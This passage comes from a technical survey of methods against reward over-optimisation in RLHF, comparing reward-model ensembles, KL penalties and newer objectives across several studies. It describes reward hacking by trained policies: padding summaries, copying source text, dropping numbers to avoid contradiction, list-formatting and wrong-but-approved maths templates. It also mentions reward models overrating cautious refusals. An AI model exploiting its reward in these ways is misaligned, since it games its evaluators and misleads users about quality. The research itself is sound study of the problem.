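The rule for combining rewards mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For XL pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, the minimum reached 88.3 per cent and the mean 90.0. Cautious rules slightly beat the mean on this task only for some ensembles of base and large models. Most of the benefit here seems to come from averaging out noise, which the mean does as well as any other rule.

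Results for the XL models were similar with PaLM-2-Large as the evaluator. Ensembles were significantly better than single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than fine-tune ensembles on summaries, but not on dialogue.

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, with 20,000 PPO steps per run, which was roughly enough to converge. Their frontiers therefore compare finished policies, not checkpoints along the way. These are T5-XXL's average scores for the dialogue policies, with the median as the ensemble's rule:

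| β | Single, base | Fine-tune, base | Pretrain, base | Single, XL | Fine-tune, XL | Pretrain, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.17 | 2.32 | 2.43 | 2.54 |
| 0.01 | – | – | – | 2.25 | 2.47 | 2.61 |

At β = 0.3 the policy barely changes, so the choice of reward makes no difference. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy trained on the single base model collapses first, followed by the one trained on the fine-tune ensemble. The pretrain ensemble does best, but its score also falls between β = 0.05 and 0.025, so a base-size ensemble still needs a KL penalty.

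Pretrain ensembles did better than fine-tune ensembles and the average single model at equal KL divergence, on both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that KL penalties and ensembles are complementary. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and a better reward model improves the policy's outputs at a given KL divergence.

T5-XXL is a weak stand-in for true quality, particularly in dialogue, where it agreed with the human labels 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the XL models it was used to evaluate. It was also trained on the same comparisons, so it may reward the same mistakes. Evaluation with PaLM-2-Large showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. For the news summaries, ensembles improved the T5-XXL score only slightly, and the pretraining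 seed made little difference.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the outputs of policies trained against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of large models with the outputs of policies each trained against a single member of that ensemble.

In dialogue, the policies turned many of their answers into lists. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50 per cent, as did training against three of its five members individually.

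Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length when the policy was trained with the ensemble. In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but the policy's summaries were much longer on average than either. The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with the original post also doubled, as the policy learned to copy. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A short summary without numbers makes few claims that could contradict the article, so every reward model scored it as consistent.

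The evidence is stronger for the summary failure than for the list failure. All members pushed the summaries in the same direction, so no rule for combining their scores could have detected the problem. Two members seem to have been less susceptible to lists, so taking the minimum score instead of the mean, which is the least cautious rule, might have restrained the lists somewhat.

Ensembles that use language models as judges instead of reward models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems with a combined reward from several language-model evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned reasoning templates that most evaluators approved even when the solution was wrong.

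### Agreement far from the data

Disagreement is most informative near the models' training examples. Further away, all members may extend the same pattern. Suppose that five models learn from short summaries that each extra word is worth 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points. For a summary 100 words longer than usual, their scores rise by 8 to 12 points. Taking the minimum still adds 8 points, even if readers would find the summary far too long. UWO with λ = 0.5 adds 9, and it keeps rewarding extra words until the summary is 500 words longer than usual, after which the variance penalty grows faster than the mean score. The models differ in how much they reward extra length, but none has learned that too much of it makes a summary worse.

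Eisenstein and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that ensembles of classifiers estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes, where members give different answers, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such inputs. The same weakness may affect other methods that don't measure distance from the data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble.

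A distance-aware penalty like AdvPO's grows as a response becomes less similar to the reward model's training data. But Eisenstein and colleagues object that uncertainty sets of this kind account only for error from the limited number of comparisons, and not for error in the pretrained model's representation of the text. The experiments with different pretraining seeds show that this representation is also a source of error.

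Ensemble members can also agree without any evidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe preference data in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. These labels don't show whether an answer is better than a refusal, so a model could add 10 points to every refusal and still predict every label equally well. If the developer fixes the zero as above, each member will tend to centre both groups near zero. All of them will then rate a typical refusal about as highly as a typical answer, and the variance will be low, as it would be if they had good evidence for those ratings.

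### What averaging guarantees

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging can remove reward hacking if the members' errors are of the right kind. Their theorem compares the KL-penalised optimum for the mean of n reward models with the optimum for the gold reward. The expected gap in gold reward shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√n. The proof has two steps:

1. For a proxy with bounded scores, the loss of gold reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the gold reward times the proxy's root-mean-square error, both measured on the reference policy's responses.
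2. If the members are independent draws whose errors average to zero on every response, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. The root-mean-square error of the mean is then σ/√n, where σ is that of a single member.

Four models therefore halve the bound, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100.

The constant is the largest possible density ratio divided by β, so it can grow very quickly as the penalty weakens. In the three-response example at β = 1, the constant is 1,000 because C has a reference probability of 0.001. The bound for the single faulty proxy is then 93 points, although the actual loss is 0.13 and no policy could lose more than 2. The theorem is therefore useful for describing how fast the gap closes, but not for predicting its size.

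The assumption that errors average to zero is the weak point. Training again with a new seed averages out the effects of the seed, but it can't correct a bias that the labels or the pretraining text produce in every run. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the root-mean-square error of the mean is

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With independent errors, five models reduce the error by 55 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it by 23 per cent, and even an unlimited number of models could reduce it by only 29 per cent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that adding correlated judges to a panel adds little information, and that disagreement among them does not reveal an error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work.

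### Cost and cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five separate reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one, both in training and in scoring each response. Many developers can afford to fine-tune five copies of an existing language model, but pretraining five is usually too expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained models so that others could study ensembles of separately pretrained models without repeating the pretraining.

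The same compute could instead go to one larger reward model. In the best-of-n results, five large models with 3.85 billion parameters in total reached 85.0 per cent on Reddit summaries, and one XL model with 3 billion reached 85.3 per cent. In dialogue, the five large models reached 79.2 per cent and the XL model 77.9 per cent. Neither option is clearly better, and the comparison leaves out the compute needed to pretrain each ensemble member separately.

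Some ensembles reduce the number of parameters by having their members share most of the network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two such designs. In a linear-layer ensemble, all members share the transformer, which is the main body of the language model, and each has its own final layer. With a 7-billion-parameter transformer and final layers of 4,096 parameters, five members add about 20,000 parameters to the transformer, whereas four more copies of it would add 28 billion. In a LoRA ensemble, each member also has its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to the shared transformer, so members can differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score it. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear-layer ensembles.

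*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested a shared network with three final layers, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the policy was trained on general instructions. PPO against one reward model over-optimised. The shared design reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, while using less memory and needing one pass through the preference data instead of three. The test covered only one dataset and small models, but it suggests that much of the extra memory and training used by separate models may be wasted when they all start from the same pretrained model.

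Ensemble members tend to learn similar scores when they are small networks trained on the same fixed representation of a response. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a loss term that keeps each member near its own random starting point, so that members still differ where the data only weakly constrain their scores.

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it returns only one score, so the developer can no longer take a minimum or penalise disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging has used only members that share a pretrained model. Sharing one saves most of the compute but gives up the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in the T5 experiments.

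## Which did better when tested side by side?

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of T5 reward models did better than single models at the same KL divergence, though small ensembles still needed a KL penalty. Four other teams have tested KL penalties and ensembles side by side. Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles could stop over-optimisation in language models, with a KL penalty as the alternative. The other three teams each proposed a new conservative objective and compared it with both KL penalties and ensembles. Every team found that its own method did best, so a lot depends on how well each team set up the methods it hoped to beat.

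### Ensembles and KL penalties in small models

Coste and colleagues followed the gold and proxy design with open models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers from AlpacaFarm. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained on human preferences. This model also labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the team flipped a quarter of the labels. Most of the proxy reward models had only 44 million parameters, and each ensemble contained five. As a baseline, the team optimised against each of the five members separately and averaged the results.

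The best-of-n test used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats and took about 700 GPU-hours. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) showed no over-optimisation at any n, with or without flipped labels. The plain mean over-optimised when some labels were flipped. Over-optimisation was hard to observe in this range without flipped labels, so the test with them is more informative.

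In the abstract, the best improvement over single models is up to 70 per cent, while in the results section it is about 75 per cent with noisy labels and 30 per cent with clean ones. None of these percentages means much, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. A rise in gold reward from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75 per cent, but adding one point to every score would make it 21 per cent. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, UWO beat the single models on 58.2 per cent of prompts, WCO on 58.3 per cent and the mean on 57.8 per cent. The over-optimisation the team saw with the mean had therefore lowered its win rate very little by that point.

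Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it but did not stop it completely, and they ended with a higher gold reward than the single models. A KL penalty on its own stopped it only at β = 0.2, and the policy then gained much less gold reward. With WCO or UWO, β = 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. For a policy 100 nats from the reference, β = 0.2 subtracts 20 points from the objective and β = 0.01 subtracts one, so the ensemble allowed a penalty that barely restricts the policy.

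That 20-fold difference in β overstates the difference in quality. A β of 0.2 ended the decline in gold reward but did not give the best policy. With noisy labels, training against a single model reached its highest final gold reward at β = 0.01, the same value that suited WCO and UWO, while the mean did best at 0.1. When each method used its own best β, the UWO policy beat the single-model policies on 63.0 per cent of prompts with noisy labels and 60.2 per cent with clean ones. These figures are the experiment's best estimate of what an ensemble adds to a well-chosen KL penalty.

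Even so, the comparison favours ensembles in one respect, because the team scored each policy at the end of training, after any decline. A developer who could stop a single-model run at its peak would lose less. If a KL penalty works much like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the best checkpoint of a single-model run would be a stronger baseline. But finding that checkpoint requires a trusted score, and ensembles made the search less necessary. When the team extended training to 10,000 steps with β = 0.01 and noisy labels, the ensemble policies stayed close to their best gold reward.

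UWO seems to have helped because its policy largely avoided responses on which the ensemble's five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20 per cent under UWO, even with a small variance penalty (λ = 0.1). With clean labels, the variance started much lower, although it still nearly tripled when PPO optimised the mean.

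Ensembles may work better with random label flips than with real human disagreement. Random flips are unrelated to answer length, so they add noise without training every model to reward the same bad feature. People who disagree may still share a preference for long or confident answers, which all five models would then learn.

The pattern held at 35 per cent label noise, with smaller training sets and with other reward models. With noisy labels, the UWO policy won 59.0 per cent of comparisons when the ensemble members had 7 million parameters and 63.1 per cent when they had 1.3 billion. The larger models needed 6,000 PPO steps because the policy improved more slowly against them. The mean was less dependable, winning only 50.8 per cent of comparisons in PPO with the 7-million-parameter models, so it did no better than a single model there.

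Coste and colleagues found no sign that training several reward models and keeping the best one could replace an ensemble. Small differences in loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which models were easy to exploit, and in best-of-n the model with the highest loss was one that did not over-optimise.

The team also published sample answers, which show the limits of the gold reward. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The WCO and UWO policies repeated themselves less but got its location wrong. WCO placed the airport 43 miles away and UWO placed it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 15 miles from the centre.

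### Blocking unfamiliar tokens

Dai and colleagues tested behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which discourages tokens that would be unusual in the reward model's training data, against five alternatives. These were PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, constrained RLHF, and four-member ensembles using UWO or WCO. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold reward model, using 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples.

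The gold reward under BSPO kept rising with all three proxies and finished highest, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' failure to errors that all four members share on unfamiliar text. They describe no KL penalty in their ensemble runs, so the result is consistent with Coste and colleagues' experiments, in which ensembles without a KL penalty also over-optimised. Dai and colleagues' main test also used clean labels, the condition in which Coste and colleagues found the least disagreement between members.

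PPO and UWO both pushed responses close to the maximum length, while WCO and the KL penalty kept them shorter. The two ensemble rules, UWO and WCO, can both reward extra length when every reward model in the ensemble does, but WCO counts only the smallest of those rewards, which probably weakened the incentive to write more.

The team tried several values of β to see whether the KL penalty would work better. With the penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near the reference, whereas BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences. One would expect this if the reward model is accurate for some responses that are far from the reference policy but similar to the reward model's training data, because a KL penalty discourages those responses too.

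It is less clear how much of BSPO's advantage comes from its own restriction, because its published pseudocode also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Dai and colleagues state that their comparison with the KL-only method is fair, but they list no KL coefficient among BSPO's settings. If that coefficient was above zero, BSPO had two restraints while its competitors each had one.

The team also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 preference labels and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. They summarised the comparisons as Elo ratings, where a 58-point lead means an expected win rate of about 58 per cent.

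| Policy | Training steps | Win rate against the original model | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca-7B | 0 | – | 1178 |
| PPO | 79 | 50.8% | 1182 |
| PPO | 158 | 46.8% | 1164 |
| WCO | 79 | 53.2% | 1202 |
| WCO | 158 | 51.8% | 1195 |
| BSPO | 79 | 57.5% | 1225 |
| BSPO | 158 | 61.5% | 1254 |

PPO became worse than the original model in the second half of training. WCO prevented most of that damage but improved the policy very little. Its final win rate of 51.8 per cent could be chance, because the standard error for a win rate near 50 per cent would be about 1.6 points even with 1,000 test prompts. BSPO kept improving and beat WCO in 56.8 per cent of direct comparisons at the end. The test included no policy trained with a KL penalty, so we can't use it to rank KL penalties against ensembles.

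Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its more pessimistic variant RPO do not use a separate reward model. In Dai and colleagues' comparisons, DPO beat the over-optimised PPO policy 62.3 per cent of the time and RPO beat it 66.6 per cent. Against BSPO, DPO won 26.3 per cent of the time and RPO 29.7 per cent. In this set-up, reinforcement learning did worse than DPO when it over-optimised and much better when BSPO restrained it.

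BSPO also did best when the team flipped 15 per cent of the labels for the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. On AlpacaFarm, where the proxy had only 20,000 labelled examples, PPO and WCO both over-optimised earlier than on UltraFeedback, while BSPO kept improving. WCO's four members all learned from the same small dataset, and combining their scores did not make up for the missing data.

### One large reward model or several small ones

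*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* is the only one of these studies to roughly match the ensemble's total size to that of the single reward model. Its method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable reward consistent with the comparison data. AdvPO and ordinary PPO both used a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model, while the main ensemble contained three models of 3 billion parameters each. The team also tested an ensemble of five LoRA adapters.

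The reward models were trained on human preferences for two tasks, dialogue with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. The team set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.05 throughout, so ordinary PPO in this comparison includes the penalty. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. If its two verdicts differed or it called a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost.

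| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO's uncertainty, as a penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

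The team did not compare the ensembles directly with ordinary PPO, but it tested both against the same opponents, which gives some indication. In dialogue, AdvPO's wins exceeded its losses by 11 points against PPO and 12.5 points against the three-model ensemble. On summaries, it led both by 57 points. The policy that penalised each response's uncertainty separately led PPO by 6.5 points in dialogue and 20 on summaries, and it led the three-model ensemble by 8.5 and 38. On this evidence, the ensemble added nothing to the KL penalty and may have made the policy worse. Indirect comparisons can mislead, though, if judges value different things in different pairings.

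The small size of the ensemble members is the most likely reason. In a separate experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the AdvPO paper tested whether each measure of uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. AdvPO's measure did so on both tasks. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Adding two more models of the same size did not fix the problem. The paper attributes this to the smaller models not having learned the preferences well enough.

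Much of AdvPO's large lead on summaries came from its reference responses, which were the answers human labellers had preferred. Giving PPO the same reference responses cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16. AdvPO then won 55 and lost 39 of the 94 prompts with a clear winner. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 12 per cent of the time. In principle, subtracting the score of a fixed reference response should not help PPO, because a constant shift in the scores leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any benefit would have to come from how PPO learns, for example from a change in the scale of its updates.

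The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which over-optimisation can inflate. For AdvPO, they looked for one where validation reward was high and uncertainty was not still rising. They also tried four sizes for AdvPO's confidence set but only one value of β in these runs. A better-tuned KL penalty and a more careful choice of checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

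In the experiment with the gold model, the AdvPO team also trained policies against a proxy after flipping 30 per cent of the labels. They set β to zero to provoke severe over-optimisation, but only ordinary PPO showed it. AdvPO kept a high gold reward and stayed close to the reference. This part of the study included neither a KL-penalised policy nor an ensemble.

### Penalising a change inside the policy

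Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared the widest range of methods. They looked for signs of over-optimisation inside the policy network and found one in its last layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for a token and returns a new list. They define a layer's energy loss as

energy loss = sum of the absolute values of the inputs − sum of the absolute values of the outputs

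and average it over the tokens in a response. Energy loss in the last layer rose during PPO in all four language models they trained. It was particularly high in responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking, such as those that were repetitive, overly cautious or off the point.

Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty for any change in this quantity:

r(x, y) − η × | energy loss of the supervised model − energy loss of the policy |

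Like a KL penalty, this discourages departures from the reference model, but it restricts a single internal quantity rather than the policy's probabilities. The team tried eight values of η from 5 to 40 and got the best results with 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries.

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the penalty: they derive an upper limit on how much information a response carries about its prompt, and argue that rising energy loss lowers this limit. The limit depends on the average of (energy loss + α)², where α is the average output size minus the average input size. This makes α the negative of the average energy loss, so the expression is the variance of the energy loss. The limit therefore doesn't change if energy loss rises by the same amount for every prompt, which leaves the experiments as the support for EPPO.

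Using Llama3-8B, the team compared EPPO with PPO, with PPO plus a KL penalty, and with several ways of combining reward models, including WARM, which averages their parameters. The reward models were trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows EPPO's lead over each method, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so a smaller lead means a stronger opponent.

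| EPPO's opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no KL penalty | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble, WCO | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

On average, the KL penalty, WCO, UWO and WARM did equally well against EPPO. All four did much better than PPO with no penalty, and better than the plain mean. The ranking varied by task. The KL penalty clearly did best on harmless dialogue, UWO and WARM on summaries, and WCO on helpful dialogue and AlpacaFarm. One possible explanation for the harmless dialogue result is that every reward model overrated cautious refusals. An ensemble would miss an error that all its members share, but a KL penalty would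 still limit its effect. Miao and colleagues don't test this. They apparently trained the ensemble policies without a KL penalty, since they list PPO with a KL penalty as a separate method.

The team tuned the KL penalty reasonably well, trying five values of β between 0.0001 and 0.5. On AlpacaFarm, EPPO's lead over the KL penalty was 49 points at β = 0.0001, 31 at β = 0.01 and 43 at β = 0.5. On summaries, the lead was smallest at β = 0.1, at 39 points. The table uses the β that worked best for the KL penalty on each task. With β = 0.0001 on AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty would have looked worse than every ensemble, including the mean.

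EPPO also beat the KL penalty in nearly every test on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, though the team did not run ensembles on these models. The closest result was Mistral-7B on harmless dialogue, where EPPO won 36 per cent of comparisons and lost 34 per cent. Other judges broadly agreed with GPT-4. On AlpacaFarm, two human annotators who didn't know which method had produced each response preferred EPPO in 49 per cent of cases and the KL penalty in 19 per cent, compared with 51 and 20 per cent for GPT-4.

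Miao and colleagues tracked win rates against the supervised model during training. Without a penalty, PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training. With a KL penalty, it stayed stable but rose less than EPPO's. They checked the ensembles differently, by looking for responses that were outliers in a representation learned by another reward model, InfoRM. The ensembles and WARM led to fewer outliers than a single reward model did, but didn't eliminate them.

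### How fair the comparisons were

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both tested ensembles over a range of KL penalties. Coste et al. found that ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop over-optimisation in PPO. Dai et al. and Miao et al. appear, from their descriptions, to have tested ensembles without that penalty, so their results are evidence about ensembles used alone. The ensembles' poor results in BSPO's tests therefore don't contradict the good results Coste et al. got by combining ensembles with a small penalty.

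The amount of computation also differs. In Coste and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five had five times as many parameters as the single reward model it was compared with. The ensemble's advantage disappeared only in the AdvPO comparison, where the totals were similar. A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh an ensemble against one larger reward model, but none of the other three studies compared the two at equal total size.

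In experiments with synthetic labels, a gold reward model scores responses consistently throughout training, which makes it easy to see quality rise and fall, but it can miss factual errors such as wrong distances to Seattle's airport. The AdvPO team and Miao and colleagues trained on human preferences and included people among the judges, so their results are closer to ordinary use. But their main judge was GPT-4, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

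Differences between training runs are another source of doubt. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds for their main comparison but, because they saw little variation, only one for their other PPO plots. The win rates for AdvPO and EPPO have no measure of variation between runs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, one of five KL-penalised runs hacked the reward while others did well, so a single unlucky run could reverse a close result. The policies in all four studies were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

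| Study | Policy and reward models | Source of truth | Methods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4-billion policy; proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion | 7-billion gold model, with and without flipped labels | KL penalty; mean, WCO and UWO, at several values of β | WCO or UWO with β = 0.01 beat a KL penalty alone |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | PaLM-2-XXS policy in dialogue; T5 reward models of 220 million to 3 billion | Human preference labels; larger models as evaluators | Single models and two kinds of ensemble, at several values of β | Ensembles did better at equal KL; small ones still needed a penalty |
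| Dai and colleagues | 7-billion policy; proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion | 8-billion gold model; GPT-4o in a separate test | KL penalty, constrained RLHF, WCO, UWO, BSPO | BSPO did best; most alternatives over-optimised |
| The AdvPO team | 7-billion policy and reward model; ensemble of three 3-billion models | Human preference labels; GPT-4 and people as judges | KL penalty, two ensembles, AdvPO, all at β = 0.05 | AdvPO did best; ensembles showed no gain over the KL penalty |
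| Miao and colleagues | 8-billion policy for the ensemble tests; three 7-billion policies for other tests | Human preference labels; GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and people as judges | KL penalty, mean, WCO, UWO, WARM, EPPO | EPPO did best; KL, WCO, UWO and WARM were level on average |

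## How can a penalty and an ensemble be combined?

The simplest combination lowers the reward where an ensemble's members disagree and also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Coste and colleagues did this by adding a small KL penalty to their ensembles. Disagreement reveals an error only if some members don't make it, but the KL penalty limits every large departure from the reference policy, including one that all the members score highly.

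The three-response example shows why a developer might combine a penalty with an ensemble. The table gives the true reward both when one of the five models scores the rare, bad response C correctly and when all five overrate it.

| Reward and KL coefficient | One member is right about C | All members overrate C |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty model, β = 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Lowest of five scores, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.75 |
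| One faulty model, β = 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Lowest of five scores, β = 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With the ensemble, raising β from 0.5 to 1.3 costs 0.24 points if one member is right, but saves 1.29 points if none is.

The penalty and the ensemble both fail when every ensemble member overrates something the reference policy already does fairly often. Suppose lists made up 8 per cent of the reference policy's answers, as in the preference data for Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment. Raising the share to about 50 per cent, as training against their ensemble did, would add only 0.61 nats to the KL divergence if nothing else changed. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be 0.06 reward points, and an undeserved bonus of 0.24 points for lists would be enough to produce the shift. Even the stricter chi-squared penalty would subtract only 0.12 points. A developer would need labels that correct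 the bias, because the ensemble members agree and the policy stays close to the reference.

### Subtracting two penalties

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, give each penalty its own coefficient. Their method, UP-RLHF, maximises the average of

r̄(x, y) − β₁ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β₂ u(x, y)

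where r̄ is the mean score of five reward models and u is the standard deviation of their scores. They argue that a KL penalty ought to measure distance from the process that wrote the training data, whose probabilities no one can calculate. A good reward model should be unsure about responses unlike its training data, so the second penalty supplies part of what distance from the reference misses.

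The five reward models form a LoRA ensemble. Each adapter multiplies two small matrices, and Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters ended up too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. They therefore stack the first matrix of every adapter into one tall matrix and train the ensemble to increase

(sum of the stack's singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

This ratio is larger when the adapters' rows point in different directions. For two adapters that each have one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

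The extra diversity hardly affected accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy stayed at 69.7 per cent for a 350-million-parameter model and rose from 71.0 to 72.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit appeared during policy training. With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose steeply over the first 50 nats, which made it hard to tell good new responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats. With diverse adapters, uncertainty rose gradually throughout.

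Zhai and colleagues then tested summarisation without the uncertainty penalty, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four random seeds. The policy trained on the mean score over-optimised significantly, even with the diverse ensemble. Adding the uncertainty penalty stopped the decline in gold reward, although the proxy reward ended lower. UP-RLHF also achieved higher gold reward than ordinary KL-penalised training in summarisation and question answering, but it both replaced the single reward model with an ensemble and added a penalty.

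The experiments include no run with the uncertainty penalty alone, so they don't show what the KL term contributes. They also don't test the uncertainty penalty with ordinary adapters, which would show whether diversity improves the final policy. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too conservative about good responses just outside the familiar range.

A similar objective can use a single reward model instead of an ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to output a mean reward and a spread for each response. The method estimates uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those of recent responses, then subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. The KL penalty has its own coefficient.

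### Training directly against a family of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, combine the two ideas without reinforcement learning. Like DPO, their method treats β times a response's log density ratio as its implied reward. Instead of fitting these implied rewards to the labels, it fits them to a trained reward model by minimising the average of

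[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) + β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ]²

If the reward model scores y₁ two points above y₂, the loss is zero when the policy's implied rewards also differ by two points, and it rises if training widens the gap further. DPO has no such stopping point when every labeller prefers y₁. With enough varied pairs, the policy that minimises the loss is the usual KL-penalised optimum for that reward model. The reward model can score all the pairs in advance, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

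Fisch and colleagues allow for a faulty reward model by using several and training the policy to improve on the reference even under the least favourable one. The rule they derive is to find the KL-penalised optimum for each reward model, then choose the optimum with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the three-response example at β = 0.5, this divergence is 2.43 nats for a model that overrates C and 0.47 for one that scores it correctly. The rule chooses the second model's optimum because the first model's moves nearly all the probability to C and so takes too much from A and B.

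The derivation exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but a short list of models does not. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, and two reward models each prefer a different response by one point. Shifting probability towards either response improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, so the worst-case objective is highest at the reference. The rule would instead shift probability towards the response that one of the models prefers.

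In practice, training uses the following loss, and the program makes the choice of reward model again for each batch:

smallest distillation loss in the family + γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The second term encourages the policy to keep giving the reference policy's usual responses, much like the imitation term in RPO. The method fits the policy to whichever reward model it can currently match most easily, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest scores.

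Fisch and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with misleading preference data. A reward model acted as the oracle and relabelled the pairs. They then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the full data. Five variants help to separate the parts of the method:

| Variant | Source of the training signal | Adds KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
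|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels | No |
| p-DPO | Labels | Yes |
| d-DPO | One reward model | No |
| dp-DPO | One reward model | Yes |
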